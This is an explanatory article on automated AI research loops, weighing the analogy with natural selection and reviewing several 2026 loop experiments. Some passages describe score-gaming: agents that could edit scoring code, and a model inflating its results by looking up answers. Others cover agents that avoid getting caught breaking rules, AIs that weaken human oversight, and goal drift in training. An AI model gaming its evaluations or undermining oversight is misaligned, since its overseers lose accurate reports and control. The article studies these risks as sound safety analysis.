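# Automated AI research and selection among training recipes

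## Training recipes, research loops and the comparison with natural selection

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve the methods developers use to train AI models. An AI agent proposes a change to a training method, trains a model with it, scores the result and keeps the change if the score is good enough. Then it starts again from the improved version. Until recently, people did every step themselves. The cycle looks much like natural selection because it produces variants, builds on the successful ones and drops the rest. Writers on AI safety have drawn both alarming and reassuring conclusions from this likeness.

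A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers, the weights. The largest models have many billions of them, and nobody sets them by hand. Training begins with random weights and a loss function, which turns the model's mistakes into a single number. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next in a text. Gradient descent works out, for each weight, whether nudging it up would raise or lower the loss, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

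w_new = w − η · ∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes (one per weight) and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The inner loop repeats this step thousands of times on fresh batches of data, turning a random network into a capable one.

A training recipe is the set of choices somebody has to make before the inner loop can start. It includes the network's architecture, the data, the loss, the optimizer (the exact rule that turns slopes into weight changes), the schedule for raising and lowering the learning rate, and the code that runs the training. Many models also go through reinforcement learning, and their recipes include a reward function, which scores the model's own outputs so that training can make high-scoring outputs more likely.

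The outer loop changes the recipe. Suppose a researcher suspects that the learning rate falls too early. She edits the schedule, trains one small model with the old version and one with the new, compares their losses on text neither model trained on, and keeps the better schedule. If r is the recipe, w(r) the weights the inner loop reaches with it, and M the metric she uses to compare results, the outer loop searches for an r that makes M(w(r)) high. There is usually no gradient to follow, and the only sure way to learn a recipe's score is to run the inner loop, which takes minutes for a toy model and months for a leading one.

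A trial is a proposed change that has been run and scored. The lineage is the record of earlier trials, with their code and results, on which later proposals build. The research loop is the cycle of proposing a change, training with it, measuring the result, and keeping or dropping the change. An automated researcher is an AI agent that carries out this loop without a person choosing each step.

### What plays the part of genes and offspring

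In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals in a population vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more descendants than others. Any population that meets all three undergoes natural selection, whatever its members are made of. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gave scientific theories, car designs and musical genres as examples, and argued that AI also meets the conditions.

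In the research loop, recipes vary between trials, which may differ in a learning rate, the mix of data or a whole block of the architecture. The next proposal normally starts from the code of a trial that did well, so it inherits everything that isn't changed. Hendrycks notes that even when developers train a new model from random weights, they reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Differential retention comes from the metric, since only high-scoring trials become the base for further trials. The trained model is closer to an organism than to a gene, because in most trials it is measured and then never used again.

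The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites because it contains nothing about genetics, puts the conditions in one line. Let z be any trait of a recipe, f the number of later trials that build on it, and δ the average amount by which those later trials differ from it in z. With bars for averages, the trait's average changes from one round to the next by

Δz̄ = [Cov(f, z) + E(f · δ)] / f̄

The covariance term measures selection. It is positive whenever the trait correlates with having more descendants, even if the trait didn't cause them. The other term covers whatever changes between a trial and its successors. In biology, those changes are largely random mutation and the reshuffling of genes. In AI research, they also include every deliberate redesign, and a lot of the disagreement about AI and evolution is over which term accounts for most of the change.

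### The dispute over evolution as a model of training

The best-known analogy with evolution in this field concerns the inner loop. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue from evolution that training yields goals other than those that developers select for. Natural selection shaped humans by a single criterion, reproductive success, and gave them appetites that served it in the ancestral environment. Once people had contraception, they went on enjoying sex but had fewer children. By analogy, gradient descent favours whatever internal machinery gives a low loss, and that machinery may aim at something that only coincided with low loss during training. Soares had earlier predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly become general, as human abilities did, and the techniques that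 kept its goals aligned with its developers' intentions stop working.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied that the human leap had a particular cause, which AI training lacks. Evolution shaped brains, which each learned for a lifetime, but nearly everything they learned disappeared at death. Pope estimates that a brain updating twice a second over a 20-year generation makes about 1.2 billion updates, while the genome gets one. If culture passes on even a ten-thousandth of what a generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. In Pope's account, the leap came when culture let humans keep some of their learning, and it was huge because so much had previously been lost.

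A developer who wanted to repeat this would have to build an inner learner whose loss function does not include human aims, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Pope thinks no sane developer would do this, if only because it is a terrible use of computing power. Developers get more from one large run than from millions of small runs with slightly different designs. OpenAI used smaller models to tune GPT-4's training, and could predict some aspects of its performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

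In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), Jan Kulveit disputes the history behind Pope's argument. He argues that animals already pass on plenty without genes, through teaching, imitation, the prenatal environment and even altered surroundings such as beaver dams. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of monkey cortex fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same act, which seems to give it ample capacity to copy a parent. If animals could already learn this way, it is odd that so large a gain was still available. Kulveit proposes instead that culture became a second evolutionary search, which ran on many brains at once, outlived each of them, and found fire, symbolic language and specialization. This search may have started abruptly, once some short piece of cultural "code" appeared. Pope's conclusion that evolution is no guide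 to AI requires that we understand the mechanism and that AI lacks it, and Kulveit denies that we understand it. He makes no confident forecast of his own, though he leans towards discontinuity.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the requirements are too strict. He asks why the inner learner must be deliberate, or billions of times stronger, when it only has to be better at the relevant things. He adds that supervision does not help much if the supervisor cannot keep up. He observes that reproduction has in a sense supervised culture throughout history, and that it did so better when culture changed slowly.

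Pope replied in a comment under Mowshowitz's post that the human leap is no evidence that optimization generally tends to produce leaps, because evolution's wasteful arrangement would have produced that leap whether or not optimization had such a tendency. The reasoning is valid, but it depends on the account of culture that Kulveit disputes.

Pope names AI systems that do AI research as one of two routes by which AI could still take off fast, with progress speeding up sharply around the time AI contributes more than humans do. He expects a smaller jump than culture gave humanity, with room for experiments along the way, and he expects alignment techniques mostly to carry over. He bases the last expectation on the record of human research. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances and foresees no catastrophic interference between any pair, only problems that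 ordinary engineering, such as retuning, can fix. Architecture choices seem "values neutral" to him, and he thinks changing the optimizer should hardly affect how nice a model is, whereas the choice of data matters a good deal. These are expectations, and he says someone should measure the interference. Mowshowitz replies that AIs contributing to AI research closely resembles humans working out how to train other humans, which is the cultural process Pope credits with humanity's jump. He thinks many fast copies of a human-level researcher would speed up progress by orders of magnitude.

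The research loop's lineage preserves what each trial taught, so it lacks the bottleneck that Pope uses to explain the human leap, and his explanation gives no reason to forecast a similar one. But he also traces the gap between human values and genetic fitness to evolution's two levels of optimization, and a research loop has two levels as well. In 2023 he could say that developers did not waste computation on massive searches over architectures and settings, but cheap automated researchers make that premise less secure. In the comment thread he also rejects the version of the analogy that compares evolution to programmers rather than to gradient descent, because what leads a programmer to choose an optimizer is nothing like what led evolution to "choose" one. That seems right for a programmer who understands why the optimizer works, but much less obviously right for a loop that keeps whatever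 scored best.

### Breeding and natural selection

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin distinguished three kinds of selection by how much thought goes into them. In methodical selection, a breeder picks parents to produce a particular result. In unconscious selection, people keep their best animals and change the breed without planning to. Natural selection has no chooser. Darwin wrote that a human breeder "can act only on external and visible characters", while nature acts on every internal organ. Someone who selects training recipes by a metric is likewise acting on an external and visible character.

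Developers choose the texts, tasks and rewards used in training, much as breeders choose which dogs reproduce. The result with dogs is fairly encouraging, since people selected them for good behavior around humans and most breeds have it. Gradient descent should be more precise than breeding because it adjusts every weight directly, while a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation. However, a dog's good temperament is weak evidence of how an animal far cleverer than its owner would behave with the same temperament.

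Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, rejects the distinction between breeding and natural selection. He argues that competition leads companies and states to adopt the AI agents that work best and to copy their rivals' better designs. An agent under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one under the rule "never break the law", so it will tend to do better and to spread. Those who insist on stricter agents fall behind their competitors. By "selfish" Hendrycks means behaviour that propagates an AI's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. In one example that closely fits automated research, an AI that helps people build better-performing AIs which happen to be harder to interpret counts as selfish, because it weakens oversight. People do choose which systems to build, but competition narrows the choice so far that, in his words,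 "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think this argument uses the term in two different senses. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) they grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. The prediction of selfishness requires blind selection, as in a feral population, where the animals control their own reproduction. Under domestication humans decide which animals breed, and aggressive dogs often leave no offspring. But breeders may equally select for viciousness, so they warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". Competition doesn't have to erode safety either. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines for crashes.

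Boudry and Friederich argue that selection can be more or less Darwinian. It becomes less so as variants borrow from one another across lineages, change in large designed leaps, and come from agents who can predict their effects. An AI that redesigned its successors would do so with foresight, and they see no reason to think it would have less foresight than a human breeder. They concede that the opacity of neural networks pushes engineering back towards trial and error. Potato breeders, who knew nothing about genes, sometimes reactivated a dormant one and got a poisonous crop. But they deny that trial and error favours selfishness in particular. I think the potato example alone is too little evidence that the concession matters more for training recipes than they allow, but it does show that trial and error can produce something harmful without favouring selfishness.

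In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry accepted the distinction in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) but argued that AI is further from the ecosystem scenario than they suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three answered that breeding can go wrong too. Testers can judge a complex AI system only by its "phenotype", meaning how it behaves, which limits their ability to catch rare catastrophic failures. Darwin made much the same point in his remark about visible characters. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) object that regulators cannot use the distinction until it has measurable thresholds.

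The research loop supports their point. People choose the metric and can switch off the computers, but software selects, trial by trial, which recipes reproduce. This is domestication if the test is who has ultimate control. In Darwin's finer classification, it is methodical selection for the metric and unconscious selection for any other traits that accompany a high score.

### The claim under test

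Applied to automated research, the comparison with natural selection yields a claim in four parts:

- Selection among recipes gets faster. Software can run trials day and night, and what counts in evolution, as Hendrycks stresses, is the number of generations rather than the years.
- Selection gets stronger. With more trials to choose from, the kept ones can stand further above the average trial on the metric. That distance, in standard deviations, is the selection strength.
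- Selection follows the metric more closely, because the person who would have dropped a high-scoring trial that looked wrong is no longer there.
- Human foresight counts for less. Foresight here means predicting what a recipe change will do before running it, including effects that the metric does not capture.

One part of the comparison can hold without the others. A laboratory could run a hundred times as many trials and still have someone read every change carefully before it goes into the recipe. The speed may even come from a process quite unlike natural selection. In its notice of the *Evolvable AI* paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that evolving AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations. That would make the search faster and less dependent on blind variation, meaning changes proposed without information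 about which are likely to succeed.

The opposing case is that automation adds foresight to the search, because automated researchers can reason about a change before trying it, perhaps better than the people they replace. People also decide what disqualifies a trial, so they can build alignment tests into the loop. Faster and stronger selection would then favor recipes that pass those tests as well as score well on the metric.

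## How an automated research loop runs

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published one of the simplest research loops, *autoresearch*, in March 2026. An AI agent gets a single graphics processor (GPU) and a program that trains a small language model, and it works overnight to improve that program. The loop has three main files. `prepare.py` supplies the data and the code that scores a model, and the agent must not change it. `train.py` contains the model, the optimizer and the training code, and the agent may change all of it. `program.md` contains the agent's instructions in ordinary English and is the only file the human edits.

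### One cycle, step by step

The agent starts by reading the current `train.py` and the log of earlier trials, then decides what to try. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes an agent making these decisions on a very similar task. The agent first made the model bigger in the ordinary way, until it concluded that extra size no longer helped within the time limit. To add capacity with less computation, it then added a sparse memory, of which the model uses only a small part at a time, and shrank the rest of the model so that training would finish in time. Once the gains were no larger than the random differences between runs, it switched to fine adjustments and repeated its measurements. Each idea depended on the results before it, so blind variation would not produce a sequence like this.

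An agent can also examine the model's answers as well as its score. *Athanor* (2026) is a system for post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful one. Twelve hours into a run, one of its agents compared the model's test answers from before training with those after 25 steps. It counted an answer as stuck repeating itself if the last part of the text compressed to less than 15% of its original length. The model tended to get stuck when it always chose the most probable next word, as most of the tests required. During training, however, it chose words with some randomness. So the agent wrote a new training routine in which the model produced a share of its practice answers by always choosing the most probable word.

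The agent then edits the training script. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026), one agent receives the best `train.py` so far and returns a complete replacement, while agents in other loops change a few lines at a time.

Training in autoresearch then runs for exactly five minutes, which allows about a hundred trials in a night. A bigger model trains on less text in that time, so extra size helps only if it makes up for the lost data. Karpathy points out that a drawback of the fixed time is that the loop finds the best recipe for one particular machine, and people with different machines can't compare their results.

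The score is validation bits per byte. The scoring code runs the model over text that it did not train on and computes

bits per byte = −Σ log₂ p(token) / (number of bytes in the text)

Here a token is a word or piece of a word, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A byte is eight bits, so a model with a score of 1 could compress the text to an eighth of its size. Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

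An agent that could edit this code could raise its score without improving the recipe. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) therefore gives its agents the autoresearch task with a list of things they may not change, including the time limit, the amount of test text and the scoring function. A run that crashes, runs out of memory or prints no readable score counts as a failure, unless the agent can quickly fix an obvious bug.

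Finally, the agent logs the result and keeps or drops the change. With r for the current recipe, r′ for the edited one and M for a score to be lowered, the rule is

r_next = r′ if M(w(r′)) < M(w(r)), and otherwise r_next = r

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this works because the result is a single number that either fell or didn't. But the rule also discards changes that would have helped only in combination with others.

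Karpathy let the loop run for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training, according to Fortune (2026). The same changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%, so their benefit was not limited to the small model, although the larger one was still fairly small.

### Three tasks and 1,197 trials

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, ran a bigger version of the loop on three tasks. In Parameter Golf, an OpenAI challenge, agents had to train the best language model they could in ten minutes on eight high-end GPUs, with the code and finished model together under 16 MB. In NanoChat-D12, the agents trained a 12-layer language model for at most 90 minutes and tried to raise its CORE score, which combines a set of language benchmarks. In CIFAR-10 Airbench96, they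 trained an image classifier as fast as possible. Each trial also had to pass a gate, which excluded any trial with a mean accuracy below 96%.

All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Ning and colleagues gave each one a speciality, such as architecture or the optimizer, with ten specialists on Parameter Golf and five on each of the other tasks. An agent has no memory of its earlier sessions, so the software shows it the best score so far, a ranking of the successful trials, a summary of past hypotheses and their outcomes, and the latest results with error messages from any crashes. The agent can search the web, read the code of earlier successful trials, and start from an older version rather than the best one. After its edit, it submits the trial with a one-sentence hypothesis and a forecast of how much the score will change. People set all this up beforehand but did not choose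 proposals or repair failures once a run had started.

Ning and colleagues built protections for the scoring into the setup instead of relying on instructions. In the CIFAR task, for example, a separate script timed the training, so the recipe could not report its own time. They also checked the edits afterwards and found that none in the NanoChat and CIFAR runs changed the scoring files. The Parameter Golf logs had an older format, so for those runs they inspected saved copies of the code.

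| Task | Trials | Kept | Start | Best | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf (bits per byte, lower is better) | 900 | 36 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | −0.81% |
| NanoChat-D12 (CORE, higher is better) | 200 | 5 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | +38.7% |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 (seconds, lower is better) | 97 | 4 | 26.36 | 25.15 | −4.59% |

Only 45 of the 1,197 trials, fewer than 4%, beat the best score before them. Another 592 were valid but no better. The remaining 560 produced no eligible score because they crashed, took too long, exceeded the size limit or missed the accuracy gate. The accuracy gate alone ruled out 81 of the 97 CIFAR trials.

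The three percentages are weak evidence of where the agents did best. In Parameter Golf, the agents started from the public record in a competition. People had already lowered the score from 1.2244, OpenAI's simple reference, to 1.0810, and the agents' further improvement was about 6% as large as that reduction. Some of the 36 successes there may also be luck, because the software kept any trial that beat the record by any amount. Late in the run, the best score went from 1.072251 to 1.072246 and then to 1.072210. Both gains were smaller than 0.0005, and the same software warned agents that they had probably exhausted a direction when five trials in a row each moved the score by less than that.

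### From a faster attention path to more training data

The large NanoChat gain began with a hardware problem. Attention layers let a language model relate each token to earlier ones. The original recipe repeated a pattern called SSSL, which has three short-range layers that cover only recent tokens, followed by one long-range layer that covers the whole preceding text. Short-range layers do less arithmetic, but they were slower on the machines that Ning and colleagues used because they ran through generic code, while the long-range layers used Flash attention, a heavily optimized routine.

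The systems specialist noticed this, and trial 7 made all 12 layers long-range. CORE rose from 0.1618 to 0.1695, but the time saved was more useful, because training now finished well inside its 90 minutes. Later agents read this in the record and used the spare time to train on more data. Trial 20 raised CORE to 0.2029, and trials 24 and 25 brought it to 0.2241 with the same approach. Progress then stalled for 130 trials, until trial 156 gained 0.0003 by adding a small adjustable bias to the model's output for each token.

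So nearly all of the 38.7% came from noticing that the recipe suited its hardware badly. Human engineers make such observations all the time, and this one was not new. Two months earlier, in his notes for autoresearch, Karpathy advised people with smaller machines to replace SSSL with L because the alternating pattern may be very inefficient for them. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that their agents combined and repaired known techniques, and that none proposed anything as original as the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

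### What the shared record contributed

The NanoChat agents could build on trial 7 because they could read about it. To find out how much this matters, Ning and colleagues ran 200 Parameter Golf trials with the same specialists and the same starting recipe, but hid the record. The agents still received the code and score of the best trial so far, along with background notes written before the run, but nothing else about what earlier agents had tried or how it had turned out.

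In the first 200 trials with the record, the agents lowered the loss by 0.73% and set 16 new best scores. Without it, they lowered the loss by 0.33% and set three best scores, the last at trial 75. The best recipe already used nearly all of the ten minutes allowed for evaluation, but agents without the record could not pass this on from one session to the next, and 61.5% of their trials went over the limit, compared with 19.0% with the record.

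Another comparison suggests that the record did more than warn agents about the time limit. Ten agents who had the record but all received the same general instructions went over the limit in 59.0% of their trials, almost as often as the agents without a record. They still set 10 new best scores and lowered the loss by 0.60%. But they repeated themselves more than the specialists did. When Ning and colleagues grouped similar hypotheses, they counted about 41 different ideas from the ten generalists and about 135 from the specialists. A single generalist lowered the loss by 0.52% and spent 32 of its 200 trials on failed edits to the same few coefficients.

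Each arrangement ran only once, so the difference between 0.52% and 0.60% could easily be chance. The gap between 0.73% and 0.33% is harder to attribute to chance, especially with 16 improvements against three, but a repeat would make it more convincing.

### What other loops pass on

Autoresearch and Ning's loop pass on the best code directly, and they can tolerate hundreds of failures. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) at Amazon worked on a 30-billion-parameter model, where feedback on a trial takes hours or days. They first built a team of specialist agents that handed unfinished work to one another, as people do, but it failed. They attribute this to unnoticed differences that accumulated with each handover, until it was no longer clear which change had caused a score.

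The version that worked launches eight identical agents per round. Seven explore different kinds of change, and one reruns the baseline to show how much scores vary by chance. The agents have no memory of earlier rounds, and they all start from the same human-checked code, not the last winner's. The recipe evolves through text passed from one round to the next. One agent summarizes the round, and another rewrites the search policy, which includes the settings that new trials should adopt and a list of dead ends that only grows.

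Over four rounds, the model's score on the public leaderboard of an NVIDIA reasoning contest rose from 0.80 to 0.86. That put it 8th among roughly 4,000 entries, and the best human entry scored 0.87. In the third round, the agents raised the model's score on their own development tests from 0.84 to 0.93, but its leaderboard score rose by only 0.01. The next policy included an instruction to stop trying to raise the development score, which then fell to 0.89 while the leaderboard score reached its peak.

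Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery because the loop changed what it counted as evidence. That is partly fair, but people had already written fixed rules requiring the policy-writing agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and the gap between the two scores as a warning. The loop also checked the leaderboard every round, so it was not strictly a held-out test, which the search never sees. The result comes from a single campaign that nobody has repeated.

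In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) also give each trial human knowledge to build on. They searched for new forms of linear attention, which needs compute in proportion to the length of a text rather than to its square, as standard attention does. Before the search, they collected about 150 notes from 100 papers. For each trial, an agent receives one of the ten best designs so far, some others for reference and the most relevant notes, and it writes a new design and the reasons for it. A second agent, the analyzer, condenses the training logs and results into a short report, which goes into a database with the code and the score. The score combines measured results with a language model's judgment of the design's complexity, efficiency and originality.

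In 1,773 rounds, the search found 105 designs that beat DeltaNet, the human-made baseline, in models of about 340 million parameters. Xu and colleagues trained five of them at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.01 over the benchmarks, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, a stronger human design. Four of the five beat Mamba2. The gains are small, but they held in models nearly four times as large, which is a harder test than most loops include.

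Xu and colleagues also traced where the designs came from. Of all the designs, 51.7% drew on the human notes, 38.2% on the experience of earlier trials, and 10.1% were new ideas. Among the 105 successful designs, the share from experience rose to 44.8% and the share of new ideas fell to 6.6%, so designs based on earlier trials succeeded more often than new ones. To separate the effects of the notes and the analyzer, they used a problem that needs much less compute, packing 26 circles into a square. The search started slowly without the notes but then improved steadily, while without the analyzer it started well and then stalled for long stretches. In circle packing, at least, human knowledge helped the search start well, and written lessons from its own trials helped it keep improving.

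In *EvoTrainer* (2026), Chen, Shi and colleagues had their agent carry forward its tools for interpreting results. The agent works on reinforcement learning recipes for mathematics, programming contests and software repair. It keeps a record of versions and decisions, a file of recurring failures, and a library of reusable analysis and repair programs. When its measurements can't explain a result, it writes new ones. These showed that one version had scored 48.80% on software tasks, rather than its real score of 31.04%, only because the model had looked up the answers in the projects' history.

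The library lets the agent reuse what it learned on one task in another. While working on software repair, the agent found that it helped to filter out groups of attempts that all earned the same reward. The training method relies on differences in reward within a group of attempts at the same task, so these groups contribute nothing. Later, on programming contests, the agent saw that about 31% of the groups had almost no variation in reward. It adapted the filter from the library, and the score rose by 1.17 points.

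The larger of two models eventually passed the hidden tests in 38.16% of software repair attempts, compared with 33.77% using the best recipe from the team's human engineers. The advantage on programming contests could have been due to chance. Chen and colleagues infer the value of each component from episodes in this one search, without rerunning it with that component removed, so their evidence is weaker than Ning's. People approved every training run and confirmed which versions to keep, so the loop was not fully automatic.

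One agent can also improve the search procedure that another agent follows. *FREEEvolve* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) changes the prompts and tools around a model but not its training recipe. Its agent decides what to test, what to keep and when to stop, following a text file of advice on how to run a search. It improved new agents by at most 1.1 points on unseen tasks with a file written by people, and by 2.2 to 13.8 points with files that another agent had revised after watching complete searches.

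### Why this resembles culture more than genes

A trial in a research loop passes on its code and a written account of what happened, which the next agent can act on at once. Pope credits this kind of inheritance with the human leap. Genes, by contrast, carry instructions for building a body but almost nothing that the body learned.

A failed trial can still contribute to later ones, unlike an animal that dies young and passes on no genes. In Parameter Golf, trial 587 found a useful change to the loss but exceeded the size limit by 2,056 bytes. The record included the exact excess, and trial 596 kept the change, freed the space elsewhere and set a new best score. On CIFAR, trial 60 was fast but missed the accuracy gate with 95.956%. Trial 70 used the same settings but halved the warm-up (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises), and it passed with 96.008%.

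Lessons also pass between lineages. Chen's filter went from software repair to programming contests, and about half of Xu's designs drew on papers that people had written for other people. Boudry and Friederich say this kind of borrowing makes selection less Darwinian.

A computer copies code exactly, which makes copied code look more like DNA, but an agent can read what it copies. It can take one useful part or go back to a version that others had abandoned. It can also leave an explanation for whoever works on the code next, as the agent in *Athanor* did when it wrote the reason for its new training routine into the file.

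In the Price equation, the keep-or-drop rule works through the covariance term. The record works through δ, the change between a trial and its successors, because it alters what the next agent proposes. When Ning and colleagues hid the record but left the keep-or-drop rule unchanged, the agents achieved less than half the gain. This is the best evidence so far that these loops depend on informed proposals as well as selection.

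Later agents inherit mistakes as easily as knowledge. If a good idea fails once through bad luck and is added to Shi's list of dead ends, later rounds will avoid it. The record is also selective. Ning's software logged each trial's hypothesis, code changes, score, running time and cause of failure. If a change also altered the model's behaviour without affecting any of these, later agents would copy the alteration along with the code but find no record of it.

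## How much faster and stronger automation makes selection

Automation can make selection among recipes faster, by shortening the time between one kept trial and the next. It can also make selection stronger, by letting each round choose from more trials, so that the winner is more extreme. Animal breeders put both effects into one formula, the breeder's equation. The version that gives progress per unit of time is

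R = i · a · σ / T

R is the response, the improvement in true merit per year or month. The selection strength, i, which breeders call selection intensity, is measured in standard deviations. The accuracy, a, is the correlation between the breeder's measurements and true merit. The spread, σ, is the standard deviation of true merit among the candidates, and T is the length of a generation.

A dairy breeder who wants to improve a herd faster can keep fewer bulls, judge each bull on more daughters, bring in outside stock, or breed the bulls younger. Some of these methods conflict, because a young bull has few daughters to judge it by.

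In the research loop, selection strength depends on how many trials compete for each place in the recipe. Accuracy depends on random differences between runs and on how well a short test predicts what the developers want. The spread comes from the proposals. An agent that only nudges the learning rate produces little spread, while one that rewrites the attention layers produces more, with both better and worse results. A generation lasts from the adoption of one change to the adoption of the next. Like breeding from young bulls, relying on five-minute trials shortens the generation but makes selection less accurate, because a short trial is weaker evidence of how the recipe would do in a run of several weeks.

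### The best of ten, a hundred and a thousand

Suppose that the true merit of proposals and the error in measuring it are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred 2.51, and the best of a thousand 3.24. Multiplying these figures by 1.41 gives the expected distance of the winner's score above the mean. Merit and error vary equally, so on average half of that distance comes from merit and half from error.

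| Trials in the round | Winner's expected score | True merit | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Running a hundred times as many trials only roughly doubles the true gain from a round of selection. Any part of the winner's score that came from luck disappears when somebody runs it again. Measuring candidates more accurately can help more than adding candidates. For the same number of runs, measuring a hundred trials ten times each gives an expected gain of 2.4, slightly more than measuring a thousand trials once each.

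Trials gain far more when they are split into successive rounds, because each round starts from the previous winner. A thousand trials gain 2.3 in a single round, about 18 in ten rounds of a hundred, and about 109 in a hundred rounds of ten. But with enough machines, the single round takes no longer than one trial, while the hundred rounds take a hundred times as long. A laboratory should therefore run wide rounds if it has plenty of machines and little time, and many narrow rounds if it has few machines.

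The figure of 109 is much too high, though, because it assumes that gains add up, that new proposals are always as varied as the first ones, and that the average proposal leaves the recipe no worse. In practice, most edits to a well-tuned recipe make it worse. If the average proposal is one unit worse than the current recipe, the hundred rounds of ten gain about 9, the ten rounds of a hundred gain about 8, and the single round gains only 1.3. If the average proposal is two units worse, the best of a hundred will appear to improve the recipe by 1.5 but will on average make it slightly worse. A loop that keeps every apparent improvement can therefore make the recipe worse while its recorded scores rise.

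The normal distribution also makes extreme values very rare, but they may be more common among research ideas. Suppose merit has a heavy tail, so the chance that a proposal's merit exceeds x falls only as 1/x². The best of N then grows roughly as √N, and a hundredfold increase in trials makes the winner about ten times better instead of twice as good. If the errors stay normal, a very high score almost always reflects real merit. The NanoChat search looks somewhat like this, since one trial out of 200 supplied more than half the total gain, although a single run can't establish the shape of a distribution.

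If the errors have the heavy tail and merit is normal, large searches become unreliable. A score of 20 could come from a recipe 20 standard deviations better than average, which effectively never happens, or from an error of 20, which happens once in 400 trials if errors follow the 1/x² rule. Almost all winners with such scores are therefore ordinary recipes with very large errors. As the number of trials grows, the winner's score keeps rising while its expected true merit falls back towards the average. Random differences between training runs are usually mild, but a scoring bug or leaked answers can produce errors of this kind, such as the looked-up answers in Chen's software repair search.

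### Throughput in a measured loop

In Ning and colleagues' loop, one agent working alone on the Parameter Golf task completed 2.26 trials an hour. Ten specialists working in parallel completed 18.15 an hour, about 80% of what a tenfold increase would give. They fell short because they shared a pool of GPUs, waited in the same queue and took turns writing to the same record. Ten agents without specialities completed 16.79 an hour.

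At these rates, 200 trials take a single agent nearly four days and the ten specialists 11 hours. Each specialist took about 33 minutes per trial, compared with 27 for the single agent, but any of them could build on a new best score as soon as it appeared in the record. The specialists set a new best about every 41 minutes and the single agent about every six hours, so a generation became roughly one-ninth as long. The specialists also lowered the loss more than ten times as much per hour, although they used far more hardware.

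Despite this pace, the last 700 of the 900 trials in the specialists' full run contributed only about a tenth of the gain. Gain depends on the spread of true merit as well as throughput, and that spread probably shrank as the agents used up the better ideas. Once the remaining differences are no larger than the noise, selection also becomes less accurate.

### Computing power and scale

The fast loops work on small models. Shi and colleagues compared research on a model of about 124 million parameters with their own post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model. They estimate that one trial costs about a thousand times more at the larger scale, and the supporting infrastructure about a hundred times more. They call these ratios illustrative, not measured, but their campaign on the larger model was indeed slow, taking several weeks for four rounds.

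Scale worsens most of the terms. Each round has fewer trials, which weakens selection, and each trial takes longer, which lengthens the generation. Accuracy also falls because noise is harder to average out. Researchers can repeat a small model's run with different random starting points, but at 30 billion parameters every repeat is another full training run. Only the spread may improve, since post-training leaves more to change, including how to construct the data and which saved version of the model to use. Shi and colleagues estimate that there are about ten times as many things to try as in the smaller problem.

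Developers can search on small models and apply the winner to a large one, but this also makes selection less accurate. Suppose, in the earlier example, that merit in small models has a correlation of 0.5 with merit in large ones. The best of a thousand small trials then gains about 1.15 in the large model, hardly more than the 1.1 from testing just ten proposals there directly. Small trials may still be the better choice because they take so little compute, but a thousand of them can help much less than their number suggests.

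The evidence on how well results carry over to other models is mixed. Karpathy's changes and most of Xu's attention designs kept some of their advantage in larger models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a less successful case, in which agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing, but the result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production models.

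A test can also be misleading when the scale stays the same. Shi's development score rose while the leaderboard score hardly moved, and much of the rise came from one type of problem, equation puzzles.

Even with a perfect test, an agent that writes experiments ten times faster needs something to run them on. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

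software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

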